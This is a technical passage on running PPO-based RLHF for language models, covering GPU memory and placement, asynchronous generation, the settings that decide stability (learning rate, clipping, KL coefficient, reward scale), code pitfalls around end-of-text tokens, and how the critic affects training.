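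Hu and colleagues' settings for PPO with 70B models on 16 A100 GPUs depend on offloading. The policy gets four of the GPUs, which have 320 GB in total if each has 80 GB. Full training would need 1,120 GB, but the weights and gradients alone need only 280 GB. They also list PPO with 7B models as possible on four RTX 4090s, gaming cards with 24 GB each.

Offloading doesn't change the calculation, so it slows training but doesn't reduce quality. The slowdown is hard to estimate from Hu and colleagues' results because they offloaded Adam's data in every run. When they ran DeepSpeed-Chat, an older framework, for comparison, they also offloaded the reward and reference models' weights. Scoring with 70B models took 2,013 seconds in DeepSpeed-Chat and 323 seconds in their own framework. The frameworks also placed the models differently, so offloading explains only part of the gap.

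Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits. A frozen 7B model shrinks from 14 GB to 7 GB at 8 bits and to 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Quantising both frozen models saves at most 21 GB (8%) of the 252 GB budget, so it isn't the first thing to try. It saves much more with a 70B reward model, which shrinks from 140 GB to 70 GB at 8 bits. A team can also train adapters on a 4-bit base model with QLoRA, which OpenRLHF supports.

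Rounding the weights changes the models' outputs slightly. If the reference model is quantised and the policy isn't, they give different probabilities before training starts, so the KL penalty includes a difference that training didn't cause. In a reward model, small errors matter most when responses have nearly equal scores. Before using a quantised reward model, a team can compare its rankings with the original's on a few hundred responses from the policy.

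Quantising the policy for generation means the GPU reads fewer bytes for each token, but the text then comes from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a correction called truncated importance sampling. It multiplies each token's update by the token's probability under the full-precision policy divided by its probability under the quantised one, up to a limit. If the two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25, the update is multiplied by 1.2. According to the survey, this correction allows quantised generation without loss of performance.

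### Placing the models on GPUs

A team can run all four models in turn on the same GPUs or give each model its own GPUs. Separate GPUs let several models run at once, but many of the GPUs sit idle while the policy generates responses. Sharing lets every stage use all the GPUs, but *RLHFless* (2026) notes that it can cause out-of-memory errors and delays when switching between models.

Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared these arrangements on up to 128 A100 GPUs in *HybridFlow*, which introduced the framework now called verl. With equal-sized models, sharing all the GPUs was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs. On larger clusters, splitting the models into two groups or giving each model its own GPUs was sometimes faster, because each model had too little work to use all the GPUs well. With a 13B policy and 70B reward and critic models, sharing was 45% faster on average than the alternatives on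 up to 64 GPUs. Sharing is therefore the natural choice for a single machine. The tests forced all responses to the same length, so they don't measure the time spent waiting for long responses to finish.

The policy also benefits from being split across GPUs differently for training and generation. A 7B model might be spread over eight GPUs for training, while generation works better with several copies on fewer GPUs each. On 16 GPUs, Sheng and colleagues cut generation time by 60% by spreading each copy over two GPUs instead of eight. The software has to rearrange the weights every time it switches between the two stages. Their method did this in 55% less time, on average, than the other frameworks they tested.

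Good generation software can matter as much as placement. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that vLLM, a program designed for generation, generated responses with a 7B model 12 times as fast as a standard training library. In Hu and colleagues' tests, OpenRLHF, which uses vLLM and separate placement, finished a step with a 7B model in 471 seconds, compared with 855 in DeepSpeed-Chat, which uses shared placement. Nearly all of the gain came from faster generation. Updates took longer in OpenRLHF (171 seconds against 126), probably because only 8 of its 16 GPUs worked on them.

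Verl lets a team use vLLM and shared placement together. Sheng and colleagues found it 3.3 times as fast as OpenRLHF on average and 3.7 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. All these comparisons date from 2024 and come from the developers of whichever framework was fastest, so they are better evidence that the techniques work than of which framework is best now.

### Generating responses during training

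Asynchronous training reduces waiting by generating the next batch of responses while the policy trains on the previous one, so the responses come from a slightly older policy. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on eight H100 GPUs, using one for generation and seven for training. Training took 38% less time, and the policy's win rate against human-written answers was 57.2%, the same as with ordinary training.

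They used online DPO, which samples two responses, ranks them with the reward model and applies the DPO loss. PPO was more sensitive to old data. In a test with a 410-million-parameter policy, they generated enough responses for $N$ updates at once, so the later updates used increasingly old data. PPO worked best with $N = 1$, almost as well with $N = 2$, and worse as $N$ increased further. A delay of one update is therefore probably safe for PPO, but longer delays are risky.

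Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, explain the problem for algorithms without a critic. To correct for old data, such algorithms weight each response by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, and with long delays a few responses can get enormous weights. The effective sample size measures how many responses really contribute:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

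Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one has a weight of 10 and the others 1, the effective sample size drops to 1.6. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when it falls and also use a baseline designed for old data. With these changes, training stayed stable on maths and general reasoning tasks with responses up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports results equal to or better than GRPO's on maths and code with old data. These tasks usually have checkable answers, so the findings may not carry over to PPO with a learned reward model.

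*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) begins training on finished responses while the policy generates the rest of the batch, without using responses from older versions of the policy. *Let It Flow* (2025) moves GPUs from generation to training once only a few long responses remain. Asynchronous training alone doesn't solve the problem of long responses. *TAILROLL* (2026) found that generation GPUs were idle just as often when training could use older data.

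### What fits on eight 80 GB GPUs

Sheng and colleagues ran PPO with four 7B models on eight A100 GPUs without offloading Adam's data, so eight A100s are enough for full training with models of this size. But their software moved the generation cache and the copy of the weights used for generation to main memory during training. Time may be a tighter limit than memory, since Li and colleagues needed about two days to run 300 steps with 4B models on eight A100s.

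The table divides the memory for each setup evenly over the eight GPUs, except where one GPU does all the generation. A setup that needs more than about 40 GB per GPU leaves less than half of each GPU's memory free and may need small batches or short responses.

| Setup | Memory for models, per GPU | Does it fit? | What must shrink | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 7B models, full training | 32 GB | Yes | Nothing, with moderate batches | Time spent waiting for long responses |
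| The same, with one GPU for generation | 36 GB on seven, 14 GB on one | Yes | GPUs available for training | Some quality if responses get too old |
| Four 13B models, full training | 59 GB, or 20 GB with Adam's data offloaded | Barely without offloading | Batch size, or data on the GPUs | Time |
| Four 34B models, full training | 153 GB, or 51 GB with Adam's data offloaded | Only with offloading | Batch size and data on the GPUs | A lot of time |
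| 7B policy and critic, 70B reward model | 47 GB, or 39 GB with an 8-bit reward model | Yes, but tightly at 16 bits | Batch size or reward-model precision | The option of starting the critic from the reward model |
| 7B policy, 70B critic and reward model, full training | 173 GB, or 58 GB with Adam's data offloaded | Only with offloading and over 900 GB of main memory | Batch size and data on the GPUs | A lot of time |
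| The same sizes, with adapters on two shared bases | 19 GB plus adapters | Yes | Number of trained parameters | Possibly quality, as this combination is untested |
| Four 7B roles, with adapters on one base | 2 GB plus adapters | Easily | Number of trained parameters | Free choice of reward model, and possibly quality with small policies |

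## Which settings and code details decide whether a PPO run works?

A PPO run that fits in memory can still produce a policy worse than the supervised model it started from. Most failures come from the settings that control how far each batch moves the policy, how far the policy may drift from the reference model, how large the rewards are, and how the policy samples responses.

Published PPO runs use very different settings. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's summarization work with open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) follows their recipe on the same task. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses PPO to train adapters on models of 70 to 410 million parameters. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026)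 runs PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table compares the settings in these four papers with those of Zheng and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

| Run | Policy learning rate | KL coefficient $\beta$ | Responses per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.0000005 | 0.05 | 128 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.000003 | 0.05 | 512 |
| *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 64 |
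| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* | 0.000005 | adjusted during training | 32 |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 256 |

The last four runs all use a clipping range of 0.2, but their learning rates differ by a factor of 10 and their fixed KL coefficients by a factor of 50. Copying a single value from one of these runs is risky because its effect depends on the other settings.

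### Learning rate, clipping and reuse of a batch

The reward hardly rises if the learning rate is too low, while too high a rate changes the policy abruptly and makes the KL divergence jump. On reasoning tasks, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that a higher learning rate raised accuracy sooner but made it fluctuate more. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choice of next token is, also fell faster. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared learning rates for PPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's chat data. The scores were noisy, but 0.000014 was a good choice on both. This is the default in Hugging Face's TRL library and 28 times the rate Zheng and colleagues used.

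The same learning rate can also produce different step sizes in different software. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports this difference from moving OpenAI's 2019 code from TensorFlow to PyTorch. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient plus a small constant. The constant keeps steps small when gradients are tiny, but it has much less effect early in training in PyTorch's version. With a constant of 0.00001, a gradient of 0.0001 and Adam's usual settings, the first step changes a weight by 91% of the learning rate in PyTorch and 24% in TensorFlow.

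Early in training with PyTorch's Adam, 2.0% of tokens had probability ratios outside the clipping range, compared with 0.46% in the original TensorFlow code. The largest ratio was 1.81 instead of 1.23. Rewriting Adam to match TensorFlow's version lowered the share of clipped tokens to 0.52%. The choice of version hardly mattered for the smallest GPT-2 model, but the largest one had sharp jumps in KL divergence with PyTorch's Adam. The share of clipped tokens, which most PPO software reports as the clip fraction, is therefore a better guide to the real step size than the learning rate.

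So few tokens reach the limit that the exact clipping range may matter little. Zheng and colleagues found that changing it had little effect, and that clipping, unlike the KL penalty, did not stabilize training. A very narrow range still wastes part of each batch, and a very wide one no longer protects the policy from large updates.

Clipping matters more when a team trains on each batch several times so that it can generate fewer responses. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) tested how many times a run can reuse a batch by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems. The runs used GRPO, which has the same clipping as PPO. Training became unstable at around 8 passes over each batch and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations.

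Neither splitting a batch into as many as eight smaller ones, each used once, nor making four passes over the data caused a collapse by itself, but combining the two sometimes did. Both increase the number of updates to the policy before it generates new responses. Huang and colleagues make 4 updates per batch, while *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* makes 16, from four passes over four smaller batches.

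Clipping can't fully prevent this drift. Once a token with a positive advantage has passed a ratio of 1.2, its gradient is zero, so nothing pulls it back. Updates for other tokens can push it further, because all tokens share the same weights. Çağatan and colleagues replace clipping with a penalty that grows with the square of the change:

$$\rho_t \hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

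With an advantage of 0.4 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this objective is highest at a ratio of 1.2. At a ratio of 1.3, its gradient is −0.2, which pulls the ratio back towards 1.2, whereas the gradient of the clipped objective is 0. In the maths experiments, training stayed stable for longer and accuracy was mostly similar, but two of the three model sizes did worse on GSM8K. Those two more often left answers unfinished or wrote in the wrong language.

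They also tried the penalty in RLHF, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with advantages computed by RLOO. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model picks the policy's answers over a baseline's, and IFEval measures how well the policy follows precise instructions.

| | Supervised model | With clipping | With the quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
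| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| IFEval | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

The policy trained with clipping gained much of its win rate by writing longer answers. But it used the same default settings as the policy trained with the quadratic penalty. The penalty leads to smaller updates, so a lower learning rate might have given the clipped policy some of the same benefits. PPO with a critic still has to be tested separately.

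### The KL coefficient

A KL coefficient that is too high keeps the policy close to the supervised model, so the reward barely improves. One that is too low lets the policy learn to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. The penalty was too weak for the reward model in two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy, which reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty took 2.5 and 4.25 points off the average reward, but the reward model's scores rose by more than that, so PPO still increased its objective. GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some were long strings of words without spaces.

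Zheng and colleagues found the KL penalty essential for long runs. With a coefficient of 0.05, responses improved considerably while the KL divergence stayed close to zero. Anthropic's researchers had used a coefficient of 0.001 and seen little effect.

Some teams adjust the coefficient during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Hugging Face gives the rule from OpenAI's 2019 code:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + \text{clip}\Big(\frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{D_{\text{target}}} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\Big)\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)$$

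Here $n$ is the number of responses since the last adjustment, and the target KL divergence was 6. If the KL divergence is 9 and each batch has 500 responses, the coefficient rises by 1% per batch and takes about 70 batches to double. At that rate, the rule can correct a slow drift but can't stop a sudden jump.

The right KL target also depends on response length, because a response's KL divergence adds up over its tokens. OpenAI's responses had 24 tokens, so a target of 6 allowed an average of 0.25 per token. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* also uses a target of 6, which would allow an average of only 0.012 per token in a 500-token response.

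### Reward scale

The KL coefficient has no meaning without the scale of the reward. If a team multiplies every score by $c$, the objective becomes

$$c\,r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = c\left[r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{c}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is best, so doubling the reward scale has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL coefficient. Suppose two summaries are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy prefers the higher-scoring summary by $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. Doubling the scores or reducing $\beta$ to 0.05 raises this to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. The outside factor also doubles the gradient, but normalising the advantages cancels that, and Adam would cancel most of it anyway.

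Changing the reward model can therefore change the strength of the KL penalty by accident. On Huang and colleagues' validation data, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.9 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Switching from the smaller to the larger model with the same $\beta$ would make the penalty about 29% weaker relative to the scores.

OpenAI's 2019 code avoids this by rescaling each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, it multiplies them by 0.5 and then subtracts 1.5. Huang and colleagues follow OpenAI's later summarization work, which only shifts the scores so that human-written summaries average zero.

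Zheng and colleagues normalise the scores during training and then clip them:

$$\tilde{r} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},\ -\delta,\ \delta\right)$$

Clipping reward scores limits how much the policy can gain from one overrated response, but a narrow limit discards much of the information in the scores. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, a limit of $\delta = 0.3$ sets 76% of them to −0.3 or 0.3. This limit kept training stable for a while, but the signs of collapse still increased slowly. Higher limits led to higher rewards and more drift. The researchers recommend a loose limit together with a KL penalty. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, without clipping, did not help. Clipping rewards, advantages and the critic's updates in the same run could make training worse.

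One common form of normalisation, reward whitening, can also change how long the responses are. It works on the reward of each token, where the last token gets the reward model's score and every token gets its share of the KL penalty. The code subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $s$ and adds the mean back:

$$r'_t = \frac{r_t - \mu}{s} + \mu = \frac{r_t}{s} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

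The last term adds the same amount to every token's reward, so it rewards or penalizes length. Suppose every summary has 50 tokens and a score of 3, and the KL penalty is negligible. Then $\mu = 0.06$ and $s = 0.42$, and the term subtracts 0.083 from each token's reward. On the original scale, 20 extra tokens lower the total reward by 0.7 points. This may explain why whitening led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate in Huang and colleagues' test. At equal length, summaries from runs with and without whitening were about equally good.

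### Comparing scores from different prompts

Normalising across a batch assumes that scores for different prompts are comparable. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant $C(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged.

Suppose two summaries of the beach post score 3.2 and 2.2, and two answers to a question about a recipe score −0.8 and −1.8. The reward model's loss would be the same if both recipe scores were 4 points higher, so the gap between the two prompts is arbitrary. Normalising all four scores together gives 1.21, 0.73, −0.73 and −1.21, which leaves the worse summary far above the better recipe answer. Clipping at 0.3 then gives 0.3, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, which leaves only a gap between the prompts and removes the differences that the reward model learned from people's choices.

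Subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt solves the problem. The group averages in RLOO and GRPO remove the constant exactly. PPO relies on the critic to learn the constant, so any error in the critic's estimate remains in the advantages. Subtracting a per-prompt baseline before clipping is therefore safer.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, avoid separate scores altogether. Their reward model reads each new response alongside an anchor, a fixed response to the same prompt, and estimates the probability that the new one is better. It judges the pair in both orders and averages the results, which removes any preference for the response in a particular position. PPO then trains the policy on this probability. If the probability follows Bradley–Terry, the reward is

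$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y^{*})\big)$$

where $y^{*}$ is the anchor and the constant $C(x)$ cancels. The reward also levels off. The first point of lead over the anchor raises it from 0.50 to 0.73, while the fifth raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993, so the policy gains little from pushing an already high score further.

On ByteDance's internal tests, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 52.3 with this method and 50.9 with ordinary PPO. Among public benchmarks, it scored higher with this method on GPQA (55.1 against 52.1) but lower on LiveCodeBench (45.9 against 47.4). A smaller version of the pairwise reward model was also more accurate than an ordinary reward model on familiar types of data (69.5% against 65.8%), so better judgements may explain part of the gain. The method takes more compute because the reward model reads two responses at a time and judges each pair twice.

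The anchors need to be consistently good or consistently bad. A random anchor may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, which again makes the rewards hard to compare. In tests with a smaller policy, the average score was 39.2 when the anchor was one random response from the supervised model, 40.1 when it was the worst of five, and 41.7 when it was the best of 30. The best of 50 worked slightly worse than the best of 30, probably because choosing from more responses favours those that the reward model overrates.

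Xu and colleagues use a KL coefficient of 0.001. Their reward is a win probability between 0 and 1, so a rise of 0.01 offsets an increase of 10 in the log-probability ratio. The penalty therefore barely constrains the policy, and the run depends on the anchors and the reward model to prevent overoptimization.

### Batch size and a moving reference model

Small batches give a noisy gradient. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) tested larger batches, normalised advantages and a moving reference model, adding one change at a time. The chat experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with a separate reward model scoring its responses, and the programming experiments used a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. The APPS columns show the share of problems Code Llama solved within five attempts, and the CodeContests column shows the share it solved within 1,000.

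| Training | Chat score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO cut the score on introductory problems by more than half. Normalising the advantages, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, reversed nearly all of that loss. On these problems, normalisation helped more than larger batches, which the paper describes as the most important change. The experiment added larger batches only after normalisation, so it can't show how much they would help without it.

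Larger batches improved programming but made no difference to the chat score, possibly because correct programs are rare. If the supervised model solves 3.9% of competition problems within five attempts, and all the problems are equally hard, about 0.8% of single attempts succeed. A batch of 64 attempts would then contain a correct program 40% of the time, while a batch of 512 would contain four on average. Each update takes more compute with a larger batch, so a team with a fixed budget has to make fewer updates.

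The moving reference model is an average of the policy's recent weights, so the KL penalty limits how quickly the policy moves instead of how far it gets from the supervised model. This is useful when tests check the programs, but riskier with a learned reward model, because the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the responses the reward model can judge. In the chat experiment, the moving reference model added only 0.002.

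### Temperature and response length

If the sampling temperature is too low, the responses to a prompt become nearly identical and PPO has little to compare. If it is too high, they contain mistakes that the policy would rarely make in normal use. You can detect the first problem from the reward variance and the second by reading some of the responses. Huang and colleagues use a temperature of 0.7. Xu and colleagues sample half of their responses as in normal use and half from a wider range of tokens.

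The training code also has to calculate probabilities at the same temperature the policy uses for sampling. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the model's raw scores for them differ by 1. The likelier token has a 73% probability at a temperature of 1 and 81% at 0.7. If the policy samples at 0.7 but the code calculates probabilities at 1, PPO trains on the wrong distribution. In an informal test by Hugging Face, leaving out the temperature made the KL divergence rise too quickly and worsened the results.

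A length limit that is too short cuts off good responses, while one that is too long wastes generation time and lets the policy pad its answers. The share of responses that reach the limit is the easiest measure to watch, and it affects the reward through the end-of-text token.

### Three details in the code

**The end-of-text token.** A language model ends its response with a special token, and the reward model is trained to score the response at that token. Its outputs at earlier tokens are meaningless because training never used them. A response that reaches the length limit without ending therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues limit summaries to 53 tokens and give unfinished ones a fixed score of −1, which also trains the policy to be brief.

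That penalty works only if finished responses usually score higher. In two examples from the paper, a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters scored finished summaries from the supervised model at −3.4 and −4.0. A policy that normally gets such scores would learn not to finish if unfinished responses got a fixed score of −1. The penalty should therefore be lower than almost all scores for finished responses.

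PPO code can read the reward from the wrong token when the end-of-text token is also used for padding, as it is in many programs. Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the code pads the shorter ones. To find a response's score, it looks for the first padding token after the response and reads the output one position earlier. If the response's own end-of-text token counts as padding, the code reads the output one token too early. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, this would give 0.24 instead of the correct 0.65. Using the same token for both purposes can also stop a supervised model from learning to end its responses, because the training code ignores padding.

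Another error can occur because generation software usually adds padding before the prompt. A search for padding from the start of the text then stops at position 0. Going back one position gives −1, which Python interprets as the last position, so the program keeps running with a wrong score. Correct code should give almost the same score wherever the padding is. For the reward model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores differed by 0.0005 on average.

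**The starting values of the reward head.** The reward head is the new last layer that turns a model's $d$ features into one score. Huang and colleagues follow OpenAI's code and draw its weights at random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. If the features are independent and have a typical size of 1, the variance of the first scores is

$$d \times \frac{1}{d+1} \approx 1$$

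so they start with a spread of about 1, whatever the size of the model. With 4,096 features, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.016. If it were 1 instead, the scores would have a spread of 64. Two responses with unrelated features would then differ by tens of points before training, and the average loss would start at about 36 instead of 0.9. Training would have to undo these random preferences before it could learn real ones. OpenAI's paper on summaries leaves out the square root by mistake, so a team that follows the paper instead of the code would start with scores that barely differ.

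### Signs of collapse

Reward and training losses can look normal in a failing run. In an ordinary PPO run by Zheng and colleagues, the reward rose and the training losses stabilized, but people and GPT-4 found the responses no better. The KL divergence from the supervised model and the length of the responses were more informative, and both increased. Perplexity, which is low when the policy is confident about each token, fell, and the distribution of reward scores developed a long tail of unusually high values. These signs fit a policy that has found a pattern the reward model overrates and is repeating it.

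Their remedy, PPO-max, combines the changes that worked best in their tests. It normalises and clips rewards using statistics from earlier batches, adds a KL penalty for each token, limits the size of gradients and uses only recent responses. It also trains the critic before PPO starts and mixes in ordinary text to preserve the policy's language skills. They left out a bonus for varied output because changing one of its limits by 10% made training collapse.

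PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps. On harmful English prompts, annotators preferred its responses 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time, with the rest tied. On ordinary requests, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons show that the whole method worked, but they don't measure how much PPO-max improved on ordinary PPO. The evidence for the individual changes comes mainly from training curves on a small set of Chinese data.

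### Diagnosing a failing run

The cheapest checks come first, because the first four need no further training:

1. Calculate the probabilities of some new responses again before the first update. Every ratio should be 1 and the KL divergence should be 0. If they aren't, the code may be using the wrong temperature or handling padding incorrectly. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has the same effect and should be off. Low precision can also cause errors. At 16-bit precision in the common bfloat16 format, log-probabilities near −5 are 0.03 apart, so the code can't register a 1% change in a token's probability. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* uses 32-bit numbers for PPO.
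2. Score several responses separately and again in a padded batch. The scores should be almost identical, and the code should read each one at the end-of-text token.
3. Count the responses that reach the length limit, and compare their penalty with the scores of finished responses.
4. Sample several responses per prompt and divide the typical standard deviation of their scores by the KL coefficient. If the result differs from that of an earlier successful run, change the coefficient to match.
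5. Train for about 50 updates and watch the clip fraction and the KL divergence. If either jumps, make only one update per batch. This removes old data as a possible cause. If the jumps continue, lower the learning rate.
6. If the reward stays flat, check whether responses to the same prompt get different scores. If they do, try a larger batch, then a higher learning rate or a lower KL coefficient. An inaccurate critic can also cause a flat reward.
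7. If the reward rises but the responses get longer and perplexity falls, read the highest-scoring responses. If they are bad, the reward model is overrating them. A higher KL coefficient or an earlier stop can limit the damage, but correcting the reward model requires better comparison pairs.

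## Why does the critic destabilise training, and can it be left out?

The critic can make a PPO run fail even when the settings are sensible and the code is correct. PPO measures every advantage against the critic's prediction, so a wrong prediction can update the policy in the wrong direction even when the reward model scored the response correctly.

A good critic makes updates less noisy by correcting for differences in reward between prompts, and it can show which part of a response raised or lowered the reward.

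Suppose a summary of the beach post mentions the first date, then includes a false statement that the couple will go swimming, and ends with a request for tips. Its reward is 0.2, while the policy's summaries of this post average 0.5. The table compares an accurate critic with one that predicts too low a reward for unfinished text (all the numbers are invented). With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage of each step is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that step.

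| Step | Accurate prediction | Advantage | Biased prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the first date | 0.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| Claims they will swim | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Asks for tips | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

The accurate critic assigns most of the penalty to the swimming claim. A method without a critic can only compare the whole summary with the average, so every step gets an advantage of −0.3. With the biased critic, even the mistaken swimming claim gets a positive advantage.

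### How a biased critic shortens responses

With $\lambda = 1$, this bias does less harm than the table suggests. The critic's error at a given point is the same whichever token comes next, so it raises the advantage of every option equally. Over many responses, this effect cancels out and only adds noise.

With $\lambda$ below 1, the advantage also depends on the critic's later predictions, and the errors in those predictions differ between options. Suppose the policy can end a response now for a reward of 1, or write another 100 tokens and also get 1. If the critic predicts 0 for all unfinished text and $\lambda$ is 0.95, stopping counts as 1 and continuing counts as $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. The policy learns to stop, even though both options earn the same reward.

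*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of failure in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on competition maths at ByteDance. The critic had started as a copy of a reward model, which tends to give lower scores to less complete responses. The earliest tokens therefore got the highest advantages, responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer, so it gave the policy no reason to prefer short responses.

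### Starting and warming up the critic

A team can instead start the critic as a copy of the policy with a new output layer. This avoids the reward model's bias against unfinished text, but the critic's first predictions are close to arbitrary. Either kind of critic benefits from a warm-up, in which the frozen policy generates responses and the critic learns to predict their final rewards.

Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the length of the warm-up. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, was 20.6% with a 50-step warm-up, 30.1% with 100 steps and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the longest warm-up overfitted the critic. During the warm-up, the critic's loss fell quickly and then slowly. They think the critic first learned the right range of values and only later learned which tokens were helpful, so a very short warm-up may end before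 the more useful learning takes place.

A warm-up may also make it easier to combine a large reward model with a small policy. The critic can then be initialised from the policy and stay small, which takes less memory than training a critic as large as the reward model.

### Rewards that fade over long responses

The usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ causes another problem. At token $t$ of a $T$-token response, the final reward has a weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$. This weight is 9% at the first token of a 48-token summary, but less than a billionth at the first token of a 500-token chat answer, so the policy learns how to start the answer almost entirely from the critic's predictions at later tokens. The critic has the same problem, because its training target normally uses the same $\lambda$.

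Yuan and colleagues solve this by using $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's target and a lower value for the policy's advantages, which they call decoupled GAE. With this change and the warm-up, AIME accuracy rose from 5.6% to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. When the policy also used $\lambda = 1$, accuracy was only 29.4%, compared with 41.3% at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, from the same company, adjust the policy's $\lambda$ to the response length $l$:

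$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With VAPO's setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is 0.8 for responses of 100 tokens and 0.998 for responses of 10,000. VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024. The score fell to 45 with a fixed $\lambda$, 33 without decoupled GAE and 11 without the warm-up. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, has no critic and scored 50. However, VAPO also used an extra loss on correct answers, so the critic may not explain the whole difference.

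For a long response, the formula passes about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ of the final reward back to the first token. With $\alpha = 0.05$, that is only two billionths, so early tokens still depend on the critic's predictions. This is consistent with the large drop without a warm-up. Later studies use larger values of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, 8% of the final reward reaches the first token, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ about half does.

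### Changing how the critic learns

A critic normally learns by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the reward. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces this with a classification task called HL-Gauss. The critic divides the range of possible rewards into 101 bins and predicts a probability for each. Its training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed reward. PPO then uses the average of the predicted distribution as the critic's prediction.

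On maths problems with rewards of 0 or 1, the ordinary critic was too optimistic about responses that were likely to fail. Wrong answers got an average advantage of −0.597 and correct ones 0.227. With HL-Gauss, both averages were about 0.46 in magnitude. HL-Gauss also raised average accuracy on five competitions from 15.9% to 18.7%, compared with 16.0% for DAPO. A critic with only two bins scored 15.5%, so classification alone does not explain the gain. These runs used $\lambda = 1$, where the critic's errors should cancel on average, so the benefit probably came from less noisy updates.

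Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for causes of instability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on these, but ordinary PPO collapsed. Their remedies include a different clipping rule, training the critic on final rewards, and restricting its predictions to the possible range of rewards, 0 to 1. Without that restriction, the critic predicted values outside this range.

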